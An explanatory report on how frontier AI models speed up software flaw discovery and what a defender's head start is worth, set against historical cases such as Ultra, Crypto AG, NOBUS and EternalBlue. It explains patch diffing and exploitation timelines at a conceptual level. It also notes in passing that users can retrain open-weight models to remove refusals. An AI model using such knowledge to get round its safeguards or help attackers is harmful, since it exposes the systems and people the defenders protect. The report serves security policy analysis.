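# Finding Software Flaws First with Frontier AI, and What a Short Cyber Lead Is Worth

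## Software flaws, exploits and patches: how the race runs

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Any moderately complex program contains flaws that nobody has found yet, so the safety of a computer system depends partly on whether the people who find them first want to have them fixed or to exploit them.

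For decades, finding software flaws took scarce human skill and a lot of time. AI models now do much of this work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic predicted in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its first update on the programme of that name, that many other developers would soon have equally capable models. The organisations with access therefore had a lead of unknown length. Its value depends on how many flaws they can find, fix or exploit before it ends, which depends on how long each step takes.

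### From a line of code to an installed update

In a hypothetical example, a programmer writing a file server forgets to limit the length of the file names it accepts. The program passes its tests, ships, and runs for years on thousands of machines. Anyone who sends it an overlong name can overwrite neighbouring memory and, by crafting the name carefully, run their own commands.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The finder, such as an outside researcher, reports the flaw to the vendor, which is the company or volunteer project that maintains the program. Someone then has to triage the report by checking that the flaw is real and judging how serious it is. This takes more work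 than one might expect. When Anthropic checks flaws its model has found in open-source software, its staff or an outside security firm reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report for the maintainers. The maintainers are often volunteers who are already sorting through many poor AI-generated reports.

Next, the vendor writes a patch and tests that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly ask developers to look for other examples of the same kind of mistake as well. The vendor then releases the patch with a public advisory and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a disclosed flaw.

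At this point those file servers are all as vulnerable as they were the day before. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, points out that a flaw is fixed for the end user only once the update is on the device. He calls this delay the "patch gap" and an earlier delay the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker may repair its driver promptly, but each phone maker that uses the chip must still build the repair into its own software and send that out.

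Organisations are slow to install patches even when no intermediary has to pass them on. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports the latest figures from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. The data predates the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so AI did not cause the slowdown.

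### The attacker's shorter path

An attacker who finds the file-name flaw only has to build an exploit and use it, while a defender has to write a patch that keeps the server working for other customers and then get users to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of the race on this difference in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Each side makes one attempt a week at its next step, and each attempt has a fixed chance of success, so the average wait in weeks is one divided by that chance. When both sides use Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance of success at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing the patch. On those figures, the attacker is ready after about seven weeks on average. The defender ships a patch after about ten, and users take another nine to install it everywhere.

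The attacker's path is shorter, but the attacker does not always finish first. If the same calculation uses the chances that Landolt and colleagues give for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker is ready after about 39, because writing exploits was then by far the hardest step. All of these chances are estimates, made from benchmark results by a panel of five simulated experts running on one language model. But the reversal makes sense, because the attacker has fewer steps and gains most from a model that speeds up the hardest one.

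A flaw is a zero-day while it has no patch, because the software's maker either does not know about it or has not yet fixed it. Once the flaw is public and patched, it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still exploit on any machine without the update. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of zero-days, counting only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and reports 90 in 2025.

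Google's analysts also track the average time between a patch and the first exploitation. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts it at about minus seven for 2025, so exploitation began, on average, about a week before the patch came out. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few long-running zero-days can pull it below zero. Kutscher does not blame AI, and says that most of the successful intrusions his firm investigated that year came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

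### Disclosure deadlines

Publishing a flaw immediately reveals it to everyone, including attackers, but a researcher who tells only the vendor may wait a long time for a fix. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors set the disclosure date, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period, usually 90 days, or after a patch.

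Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47, for example, is published on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor can promise one within two more weeks. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90. The team added the 30-day wait because vendors kept objecting to publication before most users had updated (Willis, 2021). By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws that Project Zero reported. Anthropic publishes after the same 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

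Landolt and colleagues list three conditions the arrangement depends on: attackers must not already know the flaw, the patch must arrive before somebody else finds the flaw independently, and turning the patch into an exploit must take longer than installing it. Capable models make all three less likely to hold. Secrecy was never very reliable. Project Zero says attackers find the same flaws often enough to affect its policy, and CISA and its partner agencies warn that a secret shared among many parties tends to leak.

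### What attackers learn from a patch

In the file-server case, the patch might be one new line that rejects names over a certain length. Anyone who compares the old and new versions, a technique called patch diffing, sees that line and knows what to send. With open-source software, this only requires reading the public change. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even when nobody has marked it as a security fix. Commercial software mostly ships as compiled machine code, which is harder to read. *CyberBinGym* (2026) starts from the older finding that patch diffing can still lead an attacker to a working exploit, and tests whether AI agents can write one from compiled updates alone.

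A patch shows what changed, but the attacker must still construct an input that triggers the fault. *PoCEvolve* (2026) analyses 26,803 public patches and finds that 70.2% contain no test files, so most do not come with a ready-made example of the fault. AI models are good at constructing such inputs. According to Landolt and colleagues, the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

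The joint guidance advises vendors against "silent fixes", in which they don't say what a patch is for, because users are far less likely to install an update when nobody tells them it matters. Because attackers study the important patches regardless, while most defenders lack the resources to, withholding this information hurts defenders more than attackers.

### Models, harnesses and safeguards

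A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers often keep the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, on their own computers and sell access over the internet. This lets them add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running filters to detect attack work, and checking who the customer is. Anthropic, for instance, lifts some of its cyber safeguards for security professionals who pass a verification process.

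Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and modify it. The developer cannot monitor its use or recall it, and a determined user can train it to stop refusing requests. A defender may therefore keep part of its lead when a rival model has working safeguards, but keeps none of it when an open-weight model of equal skill is released.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. The one Anthropic offers to qualifying security teams helps the model map a codebase, start several subagents to scan it, triage what they find and write reports. A weaker model in a good harness can do better than a stronger model without one, so it is hard to say exactly how far ahead any model is.

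### Three leads that people confuse

A "cyber lead" can mean a better model, knowledge of particular flaws, or a better position on actual machines. Landolt and colleagues call the first a "capability gap" and the second an "information gap". The two gaps close in different ways.

A lead in models lasts until another model reaches the same skill. The advantage of knowing about a flaw lasts until someone else finds it or users install the patch, which may happen long before or long after rival models catch up. The most durable lead is in position, meaning which systems are already patched or already broken into. A server with the file-name patch stays closed to that attack even when everyone has a better model. An intruder who got in before the patch also keeps their access, since patching does not remove anyone already inside. Kutscher describes malware on network devices that routinely survives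 reboots and standard clean-up, and that has stayed in place for nearly 400 days.

A better model helps defenders or attackers only after they have used it to find flaws and have then patched or broken into the affected machines. Both steps take time. A company whose model is six months ahead may have software no safer than anyone else's if the flaws it has found are still unpatched.

### The head-start arithmetic

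Suppose defenders get a capability L days before attackers do, and triage, patching and installation together take T days. A flaw found on day *d* is closed on day *d* + T, so defenders close it within their head start only if they find it before day L − T.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let L be 200 days and T be 50 days: ten for triage, fifteen for the patch and twenty-five for installation. The defenders find ten flaws a day.

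| Case | L | T | Find it before day | Flaws found in head start | Closed in time | Still open on day L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 50 | 150 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| L halves | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| T doubles | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Halving the head start L and doubling the repair time T both cut the share of flaws closed in time from 75% to 50%, because that share is 1 − T/L. But only doubling T leaves more flaws open when the head start ends. At a steady rate of discovery, the number found but still open at that point is ten times T, regardless of L. A longer head start therefore lets defenders close more flaws in total, but only faster repair reduces the number still open when attackers catch up.

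The formula leaves out the time attackers need to find a flaw and build an exploit after they get an equal model on day L. If that takes ten days, the cut-off moves from day 150 to day 160. But the formula also leaves out attacks that use the patches themselves. Releasing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and installation takes another 25 days. During that time, an attacker with an older model may be able to exploit a flaw that the model could never have found unaided, well before day L.

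Published figures suggest that T is about two months, not counting triage. Anthropic reports an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and Verizon reports a median of 43 days for installation. The two figures come from different sets of software, and Anthropic's average is probably low because most of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched at the time.

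T also grows with the workload. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. If the maintainers in the example can take on only four flaws a day instead of ten, they close 600 in time (four a day for 150 days), however many more the model finds. Which 600 they close depends on the quality of the triage.

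## Secret codebreaking leads: Ultra and Crypto AG, 1939 to 2018

Defenders who use a head start to patch flaws reveal each flaw when they fix it. An intelligence agency normally tells nobody what it has found, and tries to act on the information without exposing its source. British codebreakers did this with German and Italian ciphers in the Second World War, and the CIA did it for decades with cipher machines from a Swiss company that it secretly owned. Both advantages lasted for years, mostly for reasons that do not apply to flaws in widely used software.

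### What Bletchley Park could read, and when

Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers. History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra* attributes Ultra's success to Britain having put all its codebreakers in one organisation in the 1920s, and to that organisation's growth, at Bletchley Park, from about 120 people in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by early 1944.

Their main target was Enigma, an electromechanical cipher machine that the German army, navy, air force, railways and secret service all used. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, explained in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that capturing a machine was not enough, because the Germans changed every key, or group of settings, at midnight. At one point, he said, they ran about fifty separate Enigma ciphers at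 once, each with its own key. Bletchley searched for the keys with "bombes", machines that Alan Turing and others developed from a Polish prototype. The bombes could not start on the army and navy keys until Bletchley had captured material to work from.

Hinsley's earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), gave the dates when the main ciphers became readable.

| Cipher | When Bletchley could read it |
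|---|---|
| German air force Enigma | Regularly from spring 1940 |
| Italian cipher for Mediterranean shipping | From the end of June 1941 |
| German naval Enigma | June 1941 to January 1942, then the new U-boat key from December 1942 |
| German army Enigma in North Africa | September to November 1941, one key again from April 1942, both within about a day from June 1942 |
| Non-Morse cipher between Berlin and its commander in Italy | From the end of May 1943 |
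| Non-Morse cipher between Berlin and its commander in the west | From March 1944, with a break around the Normandy landings |

The naval gap began in February 1942, when the U-boats switched from a three-wheel Enigma to a four-wheel one. Bletchley could not read their messages again until December, even though the Germans never concluded that anyone was reading Enigma.

Shipping losses fell both times that Bletchley could read the U-boats' key, which suggests what the access was worth. In the four months to June 1941, U-boats sank about 282,000 tons a month. In the second half of the year, when the Admiralty could read their orders and steer convoys around them, they averaged 120,000. Losses on the convoy routes rose sharply when the U-boats returned there in autumn 1942 with a key Bletchley could not read. They fell again after December, when Bletchley could read it, even though more U-boats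 were at sea. Codebreaking may not explain all of these changes, because the U-boats had spent much of the time when their key was unreadable off the American coast, and both fleets were changing.

Knowing the enemy's plans did not always help. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German attack and still lost the island, although they inflicted very heavy losses on the Germans. Early in 1942 the British could read where Axis supply ships were going but could do little to stop them, because German air power had neutralised Malta, the base for attacks on the ships. Hinsley gives Ultra less credit at Alamein than the British superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

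### Using the source without losing it

Keeping a source secret limits how its owner can use it. If the British had acted on every decrypt, the Germans might have noticed and changed their ciphers. Hinsley thought that making the ciphers secure would have been difficult but possible. British commanders therefore needed another explanation for any action that Ultra made possible.

In the Mediterranean, the British at times sank 40% to 60% of the enemy ships bound for North Africa. Before attacking a ship, they had to arrange for an aircraft or submarine to find it, apparently by chance, and send a sighting signal that the enemy would intercept. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

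Ultra was harder to hide in the Atlantic, where the British used it to steer ships away from U-boats, because it is difficult to invent a reason for the absence of ships. The Germans were sighting fewer convoys even though they had more U-boats. The British therefore instructed their pilots to tell German interrogators about a fictitious radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. A German inquiry blamed the radar after cipher experts said that Enigma could not be at fault. The Germans also dismissed an Italian warning that the Allies seemed to be reading German messages.

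Keeping Ultra secret limited its use. Bletchley produced plenty of decrypts during the Norwegian campaign of 1940, but Hinsley says they were of no practical use because Britain had no secure procedures for getting them to commanders. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Britain sent the Soviets regular summaries disguised as leaks from senior German officers. It held back detail because it knew that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. Churchill wanted to share more, but the Ultra authorities resisted. Around the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was giving Moscow the actual decrypts. Ultra survived this leak because the Soviets had no reason to tell Germany.

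Ultra stayed secret for almost thirty years after the war. Until the 1970s, writers of memoirs and histories either did not know about it or could not mention it. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits the first revelations to Gustave Bertrand and F. W. Winterbotham.

### How far Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe, the Mediterranean and the Atlantic by "not less than two years and probably by four years". He did not think it won the war, because Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and he believed the combined strength of the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain would eventually have defeated Germany even without it.

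He argued that without Ultra, the Allies could not realistically have invaded France before 1946. He thought Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942. The Allies would then have finished conquering North Africa at least a year late, in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, and would have had to delay the Normandy landings. They could have abandoned the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, but only after controlling the U-boats, which would have taken much longer without Ultra. By 1946, Germany would have finished its coastal defences and brought new submarines and jet aircraft into service.

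At the end of the 1993 talk, a questioner raised the atomic bomb. Hinsley called this speculation but agreed that the chance of the Allies using it on Germany would have been "quite high". This seriously weakens the estimate that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years. The United States had a usable bomb by August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. If the bomb had ended the war in Europe by August 1946, Ultra would have saved between a few months and about fifteen months.

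The rest of the chain is also uncertain. Hinsley himself said that the Allies might have moved resources from the Pacific, or that the Soviets might have beaten Germany alone, and that even counterfactual historians could not settle such questions. The final defeat of the U-boats in 1943 took long-range air cover, better radar and carrier groups as well as Ultra. A review in The Spectator (1984) warned that the surviving intelligence records are fragmentary and often misleading, and that people want to believe one person's ingenuity can decide a war. In a letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, reproduced in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, a correspondent questions several details of the 1993 talk but adds that Hinsley was addressing a general audience and did not know the journal would publish the text.

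The evidence that Ultra saved ships and helped keep Rommel out of Egypt is good. The number of years is one well-informed participant's guess.

### A company that sold weak ciphers

The Italian shipping cipher that Bletchley broke in 1941 ran on a machine from the firm of Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor. Hagelin later founded Crypto AG, a Swiss company that became one of the world's leading makers of cipher machines. The National Security Archive (2020) describes a 1951 meeting between Hagelin and the American codebreaker William Friedman at a Washington club. The meeting reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States influence over the company's machines.

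In 1970, when Hagelin retired, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company together. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that they signed the agreement in Munich and gave the operation the code names Minerva and Rubicon.

The best public account of the machines is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services. According to the report, the company made both "strong" and "weak" devices, and exported weak ones whose encryption an agency could break with realistic effort. A cipher can look complicated and still contain a regularity that makes the key much easier to find for someone who knows the design, so choosing their own keys and keeping them secret did not protect buyers of the weak devices.

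Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, puts the number of buyer nations at more than 100. In a history quoted by The Daily Beast, the CIA boasted that governments paid good money to have their most secret messages read by at least two foreign countries, and perhaps five or six.

### Suspicion without proof

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office to check, and it recommended testing a machine from abroad. Finding a suitable one, from a neighbouring state, took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor disprove the allegation, though the machine's circuits did not match the user manual.

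The Crypto AG operation also survived a public hint from President Reagan in April 1986. After a bomb went off in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, Reagan described on television the orders that Tripoli had sent to its embassy in East Berlin and the embassy's report of success. Libya used Crypto AG machines, so his account risked revealing that their messages could be read. The British had sent aircraft on sham reconnaissance flights to avoid giving such a hint about Ultra, but Reagan needed to justify an air raid to the public.

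Iran arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The company dismissed him soon after his return, and he told his story to the press. The Swiss police questioned him and 20 others connected with the firm. Two of them could describe alleged tampering, but the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German capital, and in May 1995 they reported that they could not establish who owned the company.

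Swiss foreign intelligence had known about Crypto AG's owners and its weak machines since autumn 1993, and was collecting technical details so that it could read the messages itself. But it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. GPDel found that only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew the truth, and that no defence minister learned of it until 2019.

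Other agencies also knew about the operation. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary with background on the affair, describes the Maximator alliance of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France, whose members exchanged the weakened algorithms. The BND left the operation in 1993 because it feared exposure, while the CIA stayed until it sold the company's assets in 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story together in February 2020. Greg Miller of the Post told NPR that he had obtained a secret CIA study, and ZDF had obtained a similar account by the BND. The Baltimore Sun had reported parts of the story years before.

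### What the Crypto AG intercepts changed

The CIA called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", but the agency was judging its own work. Two of the most important targets, the Soviet Union and China, were never customers. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US Overseas Espionage* (2020) notes that both relied on their own cipher technology.

Swissinfo reports a claim that the intercepts changed the course of the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Iran still held the American hostages for 444 days, so any help the intercepts gave the negotiators did not come quickly. The intercepts gave Reagan evidence to justify a raid after the discotheque bombing, but they had not prevented the bombing. A member of the GPDel credits them with helping Switzerland in a later hostage affair in Libya.

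GPDel says it knows of specific cases in which the Swiss authorities and army benefited greatly, but does not describe them. It adds that the knowledge could lose its value quickly because ciphers and access to the messages changed. Switzerland had to build a satellite interception system to keep using what it knew, and the system was not fully running until 2006. Hinsley could compare decrypts with the orders that followed them, but nobody outside the agencies can yet do this for Crypto AG. There is good evidence that the operation produced a great deal of information, but much less evidence that it changed outcomes.

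### Why these secrets lasted, and why software flaws differ

Neither Germany nor Crypto AG's customers knew that anyone was reading their messages, and interception gave them little chance to find out, because listening to a radio signal does nothing to the machine that sent it. The Germans could only guess from how the Allies acted on what they read, which is why cover stories worked. A software exploit, by contrast, has to act on the target's own computer, where it may leave files, log entries or a crash, and a defender who recovers the exploit can often work out which flaw it used. Every use therefore risks revealing the flaw, though some intrusions go unnoticed for a long time.

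The victims also could not easily check whether their machines were secure. German experts could examine an Enigma freely, but its weakness depended on British machinery they had not imagined. In the Swiss case, it took years to obtain one suitable machine, and the test was inconclusive. By contrast, anyone can get a copy of a widely used program and test it, and an input that triggers a fault will convince the vendor. Even if the software is compiled, a researcher can test it without a foreign government's permission. Software is also easier to repair, because a vendor can send one patch to every user, whereas Crypto AG's customers would have had to replace their machines.

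Others also found these weaknesses. The Poles attacked Enigma before the British did, and at least half a dozen services knew about Crypto AG's algorithms. The secrets lasted because almost everyone who learned them was an ally or an intelligence agency that also wanted to keep reading the messages. But the people looking for software flaws include researchers who want to publish, companies that pay for reports and the vendor's own engineers. A single report from any of them can end the advantage. The vendor can also end it accidentally by rewriting the faulty code for some other reason, much as the fourth Enigma wheel shut out Bletchley.

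Crypto AG could also choose who got the weak machines, and GPDel is satisfied that the company never supplied them to the Swiss authorities. A flaw in a common operating system or web browser, by contrast, affects computers in the finder's own government, hospitals and banks as well as the enemy's. An agency that keeps such a flaw secret leaves its own country's computers exposed to anyone else who finds it, and must bet that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can.

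## Keeping or disclosing flaws: the "nobody but us" doctrine, 1990s to 2021

Michael Hayden, who ran the US National Security Agency (NSA) from 1999 to 2005, explained the "nobody but us" (NOBUS) doctrine to The Washington Post in 2013. He said that when the agency found a weakness, it had to judge who else could use it. If breaking some encryption took acres of supercomputers, the agency could assume that it alone had them. Hayden saw no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed.

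The NSA both reads foreign communications and protects American ones. Buchanan (2017), in *Nobody But Us*, points out that these jobs used to involve different technology. In the Second World War, the Germans relied on Enigma and American forces on SIGABA, a different rotor machine, so an attack on Enigma did not make SIGABA less secure. By the 1990s, governments were moving to the same commercial hardware and software, so the two jobs could conflict over a single flaw. Officials call these competing interests "equities".

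### What made an advantage exclusive

Hayden's example relied on computing power, but access or skill could also make a weakness exclusive. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American cables and companies, and some weaknesses are useful only to someone who can intercept the traffic. Herr, Schneier and Morris suggest in *Taking Stock* (2017) that an intelligence agency can combine several minor or awkward flaws into one working exploit, while less capable groups may have to wait for a flaw they can use immediately.

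A rival without supercomputers couldn't use Hayden's encryption weakness even if they knew all about it, but anyone who learned about the file-name flaw in the earlier example could exploit it from a laptop. For most software flaws, "nobody but us" therefore means only that nobody else will learn about the flaw, which is much harder to be confident about.

Buchanan describes the period when the United States could rely on NOBUS as a golden age of signals intelligence that has since declined. Shared technology increased the harm from wrongly judging that no one else could exploit a flaw, and other changes made that mistake more likely. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, large internet companies encrypted more of their traffic, which reduced what an agency could learn by tapping a cable. Governments and criminals also became able to buy hacking skills. In *Zero Days, Thousands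 of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) cite an exploit developer who knew of more than 18 companies selling exploits in the American market alone. They conclude that any serious attacker can probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

Even a weakness that required a secret key to exploit could be taken over by someone else. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA designed Dual EC, a standard method of generating random numbers, so that whoever held a secret number could predict its output. The firewall maker Juniper used Dual EC with a different constant from the standard's. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its software, and outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced this constant in 2012. Whoever chose the new constant could probably decrypt customers' traffic.

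### Heartbleed and the public defence of secrecy

In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the same flaw within days of each other. The flaw, later called Heartbleed, had existed for years in OpenSSL, an encryption library that supported up to two-thirds of web traffic. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys.

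Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it, which the government denied. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then publicly explained how officials decide whether to disclose a flaw. He said that keeping a huge stock of flaws secret would leave Americans exposed, but that disclosing every one would mean giving up valuable intelligence.

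Ablon and Bogart reproduce Daniel's nine questions. Four are about the damage others could do: how widely people use the software, how serious the risk is, how much harm an enemy could cause, and whether the government would notice the attacks. Two are about the intelligence: how badly officials need it and whether they could get it another way. The other three are whether officials could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it, how likely someone else is to find it, and whether the vendor can fix it. Daniel did not say how much weight each answer carried, so outsiders could not check whether the government was applying the questions well.

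The formal procedure was the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dated from around 2010. The government had kept it secret, and Daniel said the White House had recently "reinvigorated" it.

### EternalBlue: a secret lost by theft

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing service. It let an intruder run commands on another computer across a network without the computer's user doing anything. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years and that the intelligence it gathered was exceptional.

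In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. One of the agency's tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files so that the attackers could demand payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

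Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days by then, so WannaCry spread through an n-day. Some of the blame therefore falls on the organisations that had not installed the patch. But the NSA had kept the flaw secret for years before Microsoft patched it, and the agency's finished exploit spared the attackers most of the work.

No public evidence shows that anyone else found the flaw independently during those years, so the NSA may have been right that others were unlikely to find it and still lost its exclusive use. The agency could lose exclusive use of a tool through theft, or by using it in an attack that others could copy. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, perhaps by copying them from an NSA attack. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found and patched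 one of five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against treating that 20% as typical of the NSA's whole stock.

The risk of theft is also hard to assess one flaw at a time. Each flaw may look safe to keep, but flaws are often stored together, so a single thief can take them all.

### The 2017 charter, step by step

The U.S. government published its rules for keeping or disclosing flaws six months after WannaCry. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hoarded exploits and lost hacking tools. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

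A review begins when an agency obtains a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The steps are:

1. The agency submits the flaw to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, its specialists discuss the case with the submitting agency within seven business days.
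4. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus if it can and by majority vote if it cannot. An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it normally reconsiders the decision every year.

The board has ten members: the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense. The White House cybersecurity coordinator ran the process.

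The board weighs four groups of interests: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, relations with companies, and relations with other countries. On defence, it considers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to discover or acquire the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. It must also ask whether enough users will install a patch to outweigh the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers. The board has options other than full disclosure or secrecy, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

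Some flaws never reach a vote because sensitive operations or agreements with foreign partners or contractors can restrict disclosure. Agencies report those cases directly to the board's chair. This exception could cover a large share of purchased exploits. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The process also excludes poor configurations and products that lack security features by design. Flaws that agencies find in ordinary security research and intend to disclose promptly do not need a review.

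Rob Joyce, the coordinator at the time, had previously led the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument for keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered". Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two critics quoted in Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, doubted that a committee could resolve such technical and operational questions. In 2015, the NSA said it disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the other 9% were.

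### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In 2017 two research teams tried to measure how often secret flaws are rediscovered. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from an unnamed private group. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection was roughly what a capable intelligence agency might hold. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws had become public, then calculated the share that would become public in each interval if the owner regularly discarded the public ones. The median was 5.76% with yearly checks, 0.87% with checks every 90 days, and about 40% with a single interval of 14 years.

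The study also estimates that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average after the group found it. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

At 5.76% a year, it would take almost 12 years for half the flaws to become public, but the study puts the median at about five, which corresponds to a yearly rate of about 13%. Part of the difference arises because the 5.76% rate counts exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaws had disappeared when a vendor rewrote the code, while the five-year estimate leaves them out. Leaving them out may exaggerate the risk of a flaw becoming public, because some had stayed secret until the rewrite. A rate between 6% and 13% seems more plausible than either figure.

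Herr and colleagues at Harvard instead looked for duplicate reports in the records of four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, which almost always happened before the patch was public. Their sample covered flaws rated high or critical, plus medium ones for OpenSSL.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
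| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures from October 2017. The July version by Herr and colleagues gave yearly rates of 15% to 20%, partly because it included duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated or that one person had submitted twice. Its abstract also suggested that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revision dropped the thought experiment behind that claim. The corrected data still has gaps. For example, it omits the well-known rediscovery of Heartbleed because OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta with finding the flaw.

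### Why the two rates differ

The RAND collection contained flaws that skilled researchers had chosen to turn into exploits, about 60% of them in closed-source software. The Harvard sample contained flaws that people had reported in open-source software, whether or not anyone could easily exploit them. Many public researchers look for flaws by "fuzzing", or feeding a program large amounts of junk data until it crashes. People who use similar tools on the same program are likely to find the same flaws, while a specialist reading the code by hand may find others.

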